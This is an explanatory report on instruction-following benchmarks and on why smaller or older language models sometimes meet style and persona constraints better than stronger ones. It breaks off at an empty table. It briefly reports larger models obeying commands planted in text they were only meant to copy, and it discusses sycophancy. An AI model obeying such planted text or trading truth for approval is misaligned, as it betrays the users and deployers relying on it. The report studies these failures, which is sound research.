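# When less capable language models follow style and behaviour constraints better than stronger ones

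## What counts as following a constraint, and what counts as a less capable model

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text. Stronger models usually follow instructions better than weaker ones. But on some requests about style, format, character or behaviour, a smaller, older or less heavily trained model does what the prompt asks more often than a stronger one.

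*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model instructed to play a six-year-old child. When a user asks for the melting point of iron, the model correctly answers 1,538 degrees Celsius, which hardly any six-year-old would know.

That prompt contains a task (give the melting point) and a constraint (answer as a small child would). A *constraint* is a requirement on how a model answers or acts: its style, format, length, persona, or the range of subjects it will discuss. *Compliance* is the share of responses that meet the constraint. *Capability* is how well a model solves tasks. The iron answer solves the task but breaks the constraint, while "really really hot, like lava" would meet the constraint without giving the melting point.

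Some constraints don't interfere with the task. A model can avoid commas and still get its sums right, so extra ability should do no harm there and may help. But the child persona requires the model to hold back something it knows, and every sign of that knowledge counts against it. *Competence leakage* is this report's term for showing knowledge or skill that the assigned persona should not have. If stronger models do worse anywhere, constraints that require them to hide what they know are an obvious place to look.

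### Where a model's habits come from

In *pretraining*, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. By default, users interact with the resulting *assistant persona*, a helpful, knowledgeable and articulate character.

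A *system prompt* is text that the deployer places before the user's messages to set the model's role and rules. An instruction to play a child would normally go there. A *reasoning model* is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train it to imitate long worked solutions, use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or do both.

### Scoring by program and scoring by judge

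The simplest way to measure compliance is to pick constraints that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of this kind. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas, output in JSON (a data format) or a fixed closing phrase. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a wrong answer passes if it is short enough.

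Even these checks can misjudge a response. If the prompt demands the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text match can fail because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a *strict* score on the raw response and a *loose* one, which passes a response if any of eight versions of it passes. The versions come from removing any combination of the formatting marks, the first line ("Sure, here it is:") and the last line. Loose scoring avoids failing a response for harmless additions, but it can also pass one that exceeded its word limit, if removing a line brings it under.

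IFEval now leaves little room to tell strong models apart. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.9%. When they wrote variants of every prompt and counted a success only if a model passed all ten prompts in a set, GPT-5 fell to 78.4%. The ranking also changed, with Google's Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th to 7th among 26 open models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) raises a second concern, that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints, so a high score may partly reflect practice on that type of test. IFEval's coverage is also narrow. *LIFT* (2026), which compares the benchmarks, lists it as having no constraints on content and none that apply to only part of a response.

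No program can decide whether an answer sounds like a six-year-old. A readability formula catches long words and long sentences, but it would miss the 1,538 degrees. For constraints like this, researchers usually ask a second language model, called a *judge model*, whether the response complies.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of seven judge models, several of them tested both with and without reasoning, with human labels on 653 constraints, each marked as met, partly met or not met. The judges agreed with the human label on 77% to 86% of constraints. But people had marked 555 of the 653 as met, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would have scored 85%, better than eight of the eleven set-ups tested. The judges were weakest on partly met constraints, which they tended to mark as fully met. A model that gets a child's tone right but a child's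 knowledge wrong is a natural example of partial compliance, so lenient judging probably hides some of the failures that matter most here.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, raises a related objection to judges: when a prompt has many constraints, the judge has trouble keeping track of them, just as the model under test does. Her own benchmark uses only programs, so it can test only what a program can check. Using a judge instead mostly means accepting a less reliable measurement in order to measure something closer to what users want.

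### Hard and soft accuracy

When a prompt carries several constraints, there are two natural ways to add up the results. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, use both in MathIF, a benchmark that attaches constraints in the style of IFEval to mathematics problems. Write I(Cᵢ) = 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it does not. For a prompt with n constraints:

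Hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)

Soft accuracy = [I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)] / n

Hard accuracy is 1 only if the response meets every constraint. Soft accuracy is the share of constraints it meets. A benchmark's score is the average over all prompts.

Suppose a prompt sets a problem and asks for fewer than 500 words, no commas, and the closing phrase "Any other questions?". The response runs to 320 words, contains two commas and ends correctly. Its hard accuracy is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. Its soft accuracy is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Neither score depends on whether the response solved the problem, which Fu and colleagues record separately.

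The choice of formula can change which model looks better. Suppose two prompts have three constraints each. Model A meets all three on one prompt and none on the other, while model B meets two on each. Model A leads 50% to 0% on the hard score (the share of prompts where every constraint is met), but model B leads 67% to 50% on the soft score (the average share of constraints met per prompt).

Which of two models follows constraints better can depend on how compliance is counted. Vasileva tested fifteen models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint on 39.4% of prompts, against 24.1% for the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When constraints were counted individually, Flash-Lite scored higher, at 56.6% to Pro's 42.1%. Part of the difference may come from output formatting rather than the constraints. The benchmark asks for the answer between two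 tags and scores only the text between them, but Pro used the tags properly in just 47% of its responses. When the tags are missing, the program scores the whole output, and Vasileva takes low tag use as a sign that reasoning has leaked into the scored text.

The gap between the formulas also depends on how many constraints a benchmark puts in each prompt. In IFEval, 305 of the 541 prompts have a single constraint, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), and for those the two measures are identical. MathIF has 140 prompts with one constraint, 140 with two and 140 with three. A hard score from one benchmark and a soft score from another are not comparable.

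### Four meanings of "less capable"

Researchers call a model weaker than another for at least four reasons.

A less capable model may have *fewer parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often release one model in several sizes, which makes this the easiest comparison to run. But "larger" doesn't always refer to parameter count alone. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) use it for any model with more training compute, whether that went into more parameters or more data.

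The less capable model may belong to an *older generation*. Generations differ in nearly everything at once, including the training data, the post-training, often the size, and the developer's idea of a good answer.

The less capable model may have had no reasoning training, or it may be the same model as the stronger one but running with less thinking effort, and so writing a shorter chain of reasoning before it answers.

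MathIF shows how differently these can behave. The Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba belong to one generation and all reason before answering, so comparing them comes fairly close to varying size alone:

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Problems solved, no constraints | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| 1.7 | 62.4% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 44.1% |
| 8 | 69.5% | 37.9% |
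| 14 | 71.4% | 50.7% |
| 32 | 72.6% | 43.8% |

Capability rises with each increase in model size. Compliance mostly rises too, but it falls twice, and a test of only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions would have suggested that larger models comply less.

To vary reasoning training while holding model size fixed, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model, on long worked solutions. Its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but its hard accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. In another experiment, they varied only the reasoning effort of a small, already trained reasoning model by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning. Soft accuracy declined as the insertions accumulated.

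On this one benchmark, then, larger models complied better on the whole, while more reasoning training and more effort went with worse compliance. These findings are compatible because a change in size leaves the training recipe roughly the same, reasoning training changes the model's habits at a constant size, and effort changes neither size nor training. A result for one of these changes therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of another. Comparisons across model families are even harder to interpret. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Meta's Llama scored below the 4-billion Qwen3 on hard accuracy (41.4% against 44.1%), but the two differ in size, starting model and training method, so we cannot tell from these scores which difference is responsible.

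### Names for the trends

*Inverse scaling* means that a measured score gets worse as capability rises. McKenzie and colleagues, who gathered cases through a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, define it more exactly as performance on a task falling as the model gets better at its original training objective, predicting text.

*U-shaped scaling* means that scores first worsen and then recover as models get larger. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, reran the contest's eleven tasks on a Google model with about five times the training compute of any in the contest, and scores on six of the tasks rose again at the largest size. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that medium-sized models become good enough to do an easier, wrong version of the task, and that only larger models can ignore it. Even with the recovery, the largest model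 often did no better than the smallest. Still, a decline up to the largest model tested is only weak evidence of how a larger one would score.

A *learned prior* is what a model tends to produce because of its training, before a particular instruction takes effect. When asked for iron's melting point, a model tends to give the textbook figure in a textbook tone, and an instruction to answer differently has to counteract that tendency.

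*Controllability* is how far instructions or other inputs can move a model to the behaviour that someone asks for. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, take the word from control theory, where it means being able to reach every possible state of a system through external inputs. They measure a more modest version by giving the model a passage that contradicts a fact it learned in training and checking whether it answers from the passage. For example, the passage might say that the Warsaw Pact's members met in Russia to dissolve it, when they met in Hungary.

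How much a model's behaviour changes in a test depends on the method used to change it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with *activation steering*, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 4 for the target trait, for following the instruction and for fluency. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, prompting averaged about 3.1 and the three steering methods between 1.1 and 2.6. When the target was as specific as using the word "hooray", two of the three steering methods had almost no effect, while prompting remained effective. All the models in the comparison had seven to nine billion parameters, so it doesn't show how either method's performance changes as models get larger.

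### Three explanations and what they predict

One proposed explanation for why a stronger model might comply less is *stronger priors*. Larger models absorb more of their training text and their output follows it more closely, so an instruction that conflicts with that text has a stronger tendency to override.

Another explanation is *post-training habits*. The developer has rewarded the model many thousands of times for being informative and articulate, and a request to be otherwise conflicts with that habit. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that telling a Qwen model to avoid casual language and exclamation marks made its answer 148 words shorter and 20% less comprehensive, though the instruction didn't ask for less information. This would fit a habit of producing content and style together, but attributing it to post-training would require the same test on the base model.

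The third candidate is *sycophancy*, which means deferring to a user's views or seeking their approval at the expense of truth or instructions. It does not easily explain the iron case, because the user wanted the model to play a child, and a model trying to please that user should have done so. Sycophancy can explain the failure only if the model was seeking the approval of the people who rated answers during training, and that is hard to distinguish from a post-training habit. It is a better explanation when the user's wishes conflict with the constraint, as when a system prompt forbids a topic and the user begs for it.

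The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Explanation | Base models | Size | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger priors | Show the effect already | Effect grows with size and training data, even with post-training held fixed | Practice at putting the prompt ahead of memory should help |
| Post-training habits | Show little or none of it | Effect follows the kind and amount of post-training; size matters only through that | Rewarding other characters and styles should help |
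| Sycophancy | Show little before training on human preferences | Effect grows only if larger models are better at guessing what pleases | Ceasing to reward agreement should help; failures should shift when the user's stated view does |

The column on base models is the most useful for telling the explanations apart, and the hardest to fill in. A base model may fail a constraint only because it does not treat the text as an instruction. McKenzie and colleagues avoid this problem on most of their tasks by offering fixed answers and comparing the probabilities the model assigns them. This works for a single word but much less well for a persona. Very small models are also hard to test. Li and colleagues left out the smaller versions of one model family because those versions responded too poorly to example prompts for anyone to measure what they knew.

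The success of retraining is weak evidence for any one of the three explanations, since all three allow it to work. It is more useful to know which training examples make the difference. Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had been teaching models to ignore the passage in front of them, because many passages in the training data did not contain the answer the model had to give. After such training, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters followed contradicting passages 15% of the time. After training without most of these faulty examples, it did so 52% of the time, even though that training set included no passages that contradicted known facts. Much of the model's apparent reliance on memory therefore came from the fine-tuning data.

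## The usual pattern: stronger models follow ordinary constraints better

Stronger models win most comparisons of ordinary constraint-following. Their lead is widest when one prompt contains many constraints.

*LIFT* measures this with long documents. A model drafts a document from a topic and an outline, and individual sections have their own constraints. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the competition back to its first official event. These constraints apply only to that section and are scored only there. Programs check constraints such as language, capital letters and word counts, while a judge model checks content, tables and lists. Since many of the constraints concern what a section must cover, a well-formatted document with no real content scores close to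 zero.

Because each constraint is attached to a section, the researchers could keep the number of constraints on one section fixed, at two for example, while adding constraints to the other sections. If the fixed section's score falls, the added constraints elsewhere are the likely cause. The researchers used four levels of density, labelled few, some, many and numerous. At each step up, a section's score fell by about 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small model from an earlier generation.

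| Model | Average with section constraints | Change per density step | Average with whole-document constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | −1.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | −0.7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | −5.5% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | −0.4% | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | −3.5% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | −0.4% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | −4.7% | 0.60 |

Even the strongest models have a limit, but they can handle more constraints before reaching it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include. The best models' performance held steady up to a threshold and then declined sharply.

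The prompts in the last column of the table have no outline, so every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval. Oddly, GPT-5 nano ties with GPT-5.5 on these prompts, despite being far behind on the structured documents. It also scores above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (0.65), though the 95% intervals overlap slightly. Its small size can't be the whole reason, because Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B and another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano (0.58), all score 0.60 or less.

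Post-training is a more likely cause. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, shares its base model with GLM-5.2 and differs only in post-training. Both average 0.86 with section constraints, but with whole-document constraints the newer version scores 0.60 and the older one 0.78, a gap well outside the intervals. Claude Opus 5 likewise scores lower than Opus 4.8, at 0.65 against 0.72. The number of constraints doesn't explain why the leading models do worse on whole-document prompts, since nearly all of them still do when both kinds of prompt contain ten constraints or fewer. The benchmark doesn't check whether a prompt's constraints conflict, so some prompts may be impossible to satisfy in full, but that alone wouldn't explain a gap between two versions of GLM. Training on the benchmark's companion dataset largely removed the difficulty for Qwen3-32B, raising its score on whole-document prompts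 from 0.60 to 0.90, above every frontier model in the comparison.

### Instructions to give the wrong answer

Most of these constraints leave a model free to do the task as well as it can. An instruction to do a familiar task wrongly is a harder test of control. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave such instructions to five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a post-training recipe, so they differ almost only in size.

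Each model saw every example twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a reversed one. The reversed versions asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Farajidizaji and Raina then calculated an *instruction-following failure rate* (IFFR):

IFFR = P(correct answer under the reversed instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

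Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly when asked normally. If it is told to return the opposite label, it still gives the true one for 27 of those 90, so its failure rate is 30%. The measure leaves out the other ten reviews because a model that can't do the task gives many wrong answers whatever it is told, and would otherwise appear to follow the instruction.

| Qwen3.5 model (billions of parameters) | Reading questions | Science questions | Sentiment of informal texts | Sentiment of financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
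|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 79.8% | 95.7% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 36.1% | 29.5% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

These numbers count against the idea that stronger priors make large models harder to redirect. Answering correctly is one of an assistant's strongest tendencies, yet the larger models gave wrong answers when asked to. The result is also relevant to the six-year-old persona that knows the melting point of iron, because a model has to suppress its knowledge to choose a wrong option reliably, and the most capable model did this best. However, picking B instead of C is a single step, while a persona has to shape every sentence of an answer.

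The decline isn't smooth. The 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the 0.8-billion one on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the arithmetic failure rate rose again at the largest size. That last increase is weak evidence, because the dataset has only 180 problems and the 27-billion model's rate varied a lot between the three wordings of the instruction (a standard deviation of nearly 9 points). The arithmetic figures for the 0.8- and 2-billion models are even less reliable, because those models solved only about 16 and 11 of the problems. On financial news, the 9-billion model's standard deviation across wordings was 47 points, so it must have followed some wordings and mostly ignored others. All the models ran with thinking mode off, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning would affect the results.

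### Thirty languages and twenty-one constraints

Size also helps with formatting outside English. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval to 30 languages and adapts prompts that don't translate, such as a demand for capital letters in Chinese. It reports an advantage of 45% to 60% for the largest open models over 8-billion-parameter ones. Within a single family, larger models also have higher average scores, but the gaps are smaller. Qwen2.5 rises from 55.7% at 7 billion parameters to 64.5% at 14 billion and 74.9% at 72 billion. Google's Gemma 2 goes from 63.1% at 9 billion to 69.1% at 27 billion, and the multilingual Aya Expanse from 48.8% at 8 billion to 63.0% at 32 billion. Size helps much less in Yoruba, where the older Qwen2 scored 19.0% at 7 billion parameters and 19.5% at 72 billion, perhaps because neither version had learned enough of the language for size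 to matter.

A finer-grained benchmark seems at first to break the pattern. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, with up to 20 constraints from a set of 21 in each prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 91.6% on the six formatting constraints, compared with 88.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 84.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

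That ranking comes from one constraint, which requires the body of the text to consist of lists made with dashes. Llama 3.1 8B met it 97% of the time, against 66% for Claude and 42% for Gemini. The checking program passes a response if at least half of *all* its lines begin with a dash, so an email whose body is a short list could fail because of its greeting, heading and sign-off, which the constraint doesn't cover. Llama may also just have been more thorough about using lists. The order reverses when we average only the other five constraints, with Claude at 93.3%, Gemini at 92.6% and Llama 3.1 8B at 90.5%.

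The readability result is harder to dismiss because readability is a matter of style, a standard formula measures it, and the small model clearly did better than Claude and Gemini. The prompt asked for a score of 70 to 80 on the Flesch scale, which rewards short words and short sentences. Llama 3.1 8B complied 77% of the time, Claude 60% and Gemini 54%. But the larger Llama 3.3 70B complied 81% of the time, so the difference probably comes from how each company trains its models to write.

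### Rules that stop helping

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports that rules in a prompt can help weaker models but hinder stronger ones. Khan gave three OpenAI models grade-school mathematics problems in three forms: the bare question, the question with a request to think step by step, and the question with a list of rules. The rules were to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense and show the steps.

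| Model and number of problems | Bare question | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this change a "prompting inversion" and suggests that GPT-5 read the rules too literally. In one problem, Suzy's phone is one year old and Ben's is "two times older". Under the rules, GPT-5 took this to mean one year plus two more, instead of the usual "twice as old".

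Khan scored the models on accuracy and didn't measure whether they followed the rules. If his explanation is right, GPT-5 got sums wrong because it followed the ban on common sense too closely. That would be a case of a strong model obeying a bad constraint rather than failing to follow one.

The explanation also rests on only three errors that GPT-5 made in the 100-problem sample. Khan didn't classify the 79 errors in the full run. One of the mistakes he attributes to GPT-4o's misplaced associations was continuing the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17. But 17 is a sensible answer, because the terms go up by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rule stated in the problem doesn't fit those terms.

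GPT-5 did no worse with the rules than with no instructions, solving 1,238 problems in both cases. With the rules, it scored 2.4 points lower than with a simple request to think step by step. That gap is probably real, since its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.0 points. The earlier advantage on GPT-4o is much less certain, because it amounts to four problems out of 100. Even if the two prompts disagreed on only those four, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

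Other evidence doesn't suggest that models become more literal as they grow. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inference, such as taking "some guests left" to imply that others stayed. Larger versions of Google's Flan-T5 were generally better at it, while the Qwen models showed no consistent trend. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) directly tested how constraints affect performance by adding self-evident ones to ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost some performance, but many models with 30 to 70 billion parameters kept only 65% to 85% of theirs. Constraints can therefore reduce performance, and they seem to reduce it more in weaker models.

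### Ways a comparison can mislead

A small model can appear to win because scores on the test are already close to the maximum. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of this ceiling effect. *SimGuide* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark for planning agents. The benchmark could detect a difference between methods in all five comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, but in three on GPT-4o and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where most tasks already had perfect scores under several of the methods. Rankings near the maximum score mean very little. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last of the seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested on avoiding contradictions, but it still scored 99.2%.

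Comparisons across vendors create a different problem, because they mix differences in size with other differences between models. On instructions to respond in a particular language, Zeng and colleagues found that Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 91.8%, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 82.4%. Gemma's advantage does not come from its small size, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 91.9% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only 58.3%.

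Judge models also make errors. In a check against human labels, *LIFT*'s judge passed 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected, and rejected only 6 of the 227 that people had accepted. Suppose two models truly fail a constraint 10% and 30% of the time. With those error rates, the judge would report failure rates of about 7% and 15%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 8. If the judge makes the same mistakes with every model, it can hide a difference but not reverse it. It could reverse one if it were more lenient towards one model's style.

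The wording of a constraint also affects how well models follow it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a model keeps to a system prompt's constraint when the user asks for something that breaks it. A stricter phrasing of the same constraint raised Qwen3-235B's score from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 98.4% to 100%. An even stricter phrasing raised Qwen's score to 82.0% but cut DeepSeek V3.1's from 88.6% to 41.1%, so which of these two models ranked higher depended on the wording.

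Small models will always beat large ones on some items, and it is tempting to pick those out. If a large model meets a constraint 95% of the time and a small one 85%, and their failures are unrelated, the small model will succeed where the large one fails on about 4% of prompts (0.85 × 0.05). Picking out single constraints has the same effect. Of the 21 constraints in the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B on six, tied on three and lost on twelve. A report that cited only those six could present them as a pattern.

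This matters for work like *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), whose argument is about the 7.7% of benchmark problems on which larger models underperformed. Averages can also mislead, because they can hide a real decline on one constraint, according to *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026). Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the constraint in advance, or by finding it in one set of prompts and confirming it in another.

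### What a fair test needs

A comparison of model sizes should use models from one family with the same post-training. If the comparison is about post-training, the models should share a base model, as the two versions of GLM do.

A test should also measure how often each model meets the constraint without being asked. For example, a small model that tends to write short answers might stay under a 100-word limit 85% of the time unprompted and 95% when told to, while a large model does so 20% of the time unprompted and 90% when told to. The small model has the higher compliance, but the instruction raised its rate by 10 points and the large model's by 70. By the definition of controllability used here, the large model is much easier to control. Farajidizaji and Raina measure this baseline by asking every question with and without the instruction, but most formatting benchmarks leave it out.

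Compliance should be reported alongside task success, since a model can meet constraints while doing little else. *LIFT* reports this in Qwen2.5-7B after training on a common dataset that rewards only checkable constraints. The model's median response shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end of training, 38% of its responses had fewer than 30 words but scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on compliance, and some of these contained little more than the required words or empty headings.

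Finally, the results need confidence intervals. At a compliance rate of 95%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 100 prompts and just under 2 points with IFEval's 541. Those margins account only for the choice of prompts, so an instruction as sensitive to phrasing as the reversed ones also needs to be tested in several wordings. Even with the three wordings that Farajidizaji and Raina used, the results for models in the middle of their size range were very uncertain.

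## Memorised text and familiar meanings that override the prompt

The larger Qwen3.5 models were better at giving a wrong answer on request, even though they knew the right one. But in older experiments, larger models were more likely to produce the familiar version of a phrase, spelling or definition when the prompt conflicted with it. The usual explanation is a strong learned prior, and simple arithmetic shows when such a prior should reduce compliance.

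### How memory and instruction compete

Suppose a user asks a model for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The usual ending, "fonder", appears many times in the model's training text, so the model learns to predict it during pretraining. Larger models assign such text a higher probability. McKenzie and colleagues cite a finding that a tenfold increase in model size led models to memorise roughly 19% more of their training data. An instruction to end the saying differently therefore has to shift a larger model's probabilities further.

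It helps to measure this in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Let m be the log-odds in favour of "fonder" when there is no instruction, and let s be how far the instruction shifts them towards "heavy". If the model chooses only between these two words, then:

Log-odds of "heavy" = s − m

Compliance = 1 / (1 + e^(m − s))

The numbers below are invented, purely as an illustration.

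| Model | Memory (m) | Instruction (s) | s − m | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | −1 | 27% |
| Large | 7 | 9 | +2 | 88% |

Both terms grow with model size. Between the small and medium models, memory grows by 3 and the instruction's effect by only 1.5, so compliance falls. Between the medium and large models, the instruction's effect grows faster than memory, so compliance recovers and the curve is U-shaped. The large model complies most often even though it has the strongest prior, at about 1,100 to 1 in favour of "fonder". Stronger priors lead to inverse scaling only if they grow faster than the effect of instructions.

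The instruction has a substantial effect on the medium model despite its low score. It raises the model's probability of writing "heavy" from 0.7% to 27%, about a fortyfold increase. The small model's probability rises about fivefold, from 12% to 62%.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured something close to these two terms in base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They used *logits*, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds between them. On factual prompts with no added context, the correct answer's logit rose with model size, while a wrong answer's logit showed no consistent trend.

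The researchers then put a false statement before the prompt, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich". This raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model but by only 2.30 in the largest. As model size increased, memory became stronger and the contradicting text had less effect, which is worse for compliance than any case in the invented table.

Larger models did not become less sensitive to context in general. When the researchers put an unrelated word such as "Calculator" before the prompt, that word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues count the growing resistance to false statements as an improvement, which it is for a model that reads unreliable web pages. But a user who wants the model to reason from a fictional premise would call the same resistance a failure to comply. The experiment used statements rather than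 instructions, so it didn't test how the effect of an instruction changes with model size.

### Three tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known evidence on instructions comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran in 2022. Eleven of the 99 submissions won third prizes. The organisers awarded no higher prize because no entry made a convincing case that the failure it described would matter in real use.

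McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four suspected causes:

- *Strong prior*: the model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt.
- *Unwanted imitation*: the model copies mistakes that are common in its training text, such as faulty logic.
- *Distractor task*: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one. For example, it completes "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog", as if the "not" were missing.
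- *Spurious few-shot*: the prompt contains correct examples that happen to share a misleading pattern, and the model follows the pattern.

These causes are interpretations, and they overlap. Wei and colleagues say all eleven tasks contain a distractor. In the task with famous quotations, the distractor is reciting the quotation.

The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and unreleased Anthropic models. Most of these were base models. Entrants could not see results on the private models while designing their tasks, which made it harder to pick examples that exploited the quirks of one series. The three strong-prior tasks described here each offered two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50% on average. Human contractors agreed with the official answer on every item they checked.

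*Resisting Correction* asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly. After two examples of correct copying, it presents a sentence with something slightly wrong in it, such as "larger language models will follow prios over directions". The model must choose between "prios" and "priors". Small models usually copied the misspelling, and larger ones corrected it more often. The decline was steeper in two series that had received post-training on human feedback, which is odd, since that training was meant to make models follow instructions. (The habits that post-training creates are the subject of the next section.)

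The quotation that should end in "heavy" comes from *Memo Trap*. In most model series, compliance fell steadily as size increased. OPT and Google's PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both began above 50% and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below 50%, and lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test because a model might start with the memorised word and still end the quotation differently. For example, "Absence makes the heart grow fonder, but the suitcase heavy" would satisfy the instruction.

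*Redefine* gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the right answer is 4. The results were noisier here, but in every series the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above 50%, while more than half of the largest scored 50% or less.

The small models could have succeeded on these tasks without understanding the instructions any better. A model that hasn't learned that "prios" is a misspelling has no tendency to correct it, and the task only requires copying. A model with only a faint memory of π could answer 4 because 462 is the only number in the prompt. In the log-odds illustration, such a model has a very small m, so even a weak instruction is enough. The prize tasks didn't control for this, but the reversed-instruction experiments on Qwen3.5 did, by counting only questions that a model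 answered correctly when asked normally.

In another prize task from this group, larger models were more likely to obey commands planted in text that they were only supposed to repeat or capitalise.

*Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, a report on inverse scaling in the magazine Communications of the ACM, describes a similar result from outside the contest. James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts". All the models had trouble predicting a plausible last word after "few", and larger ones did worse. Michaelov thinks larger models become better at learning that squirrels go with nuts, and that this association outweighs the effect of "few". He doubts that they become worse at handling "few" itself. McKenzie and colleagues cite another outside experiment, which swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions. Larger models then wrote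 less accurate code than smaller ones.

### Larger models and solved examples

When Wei and colleagues reran the contest's eleven prize tasks on PaLM, six became U-shaped, one improved steadily with size and four still got worse. The table gives their results for the three strong-prior tasks just described and for *Pattern Match Suppression*, which asks a model to end a repeating sequence such as A, B, A, B unexpectedly. The last two columns give the results when the prompt included one solved example.

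| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 1 billion, one example | 540 billion, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
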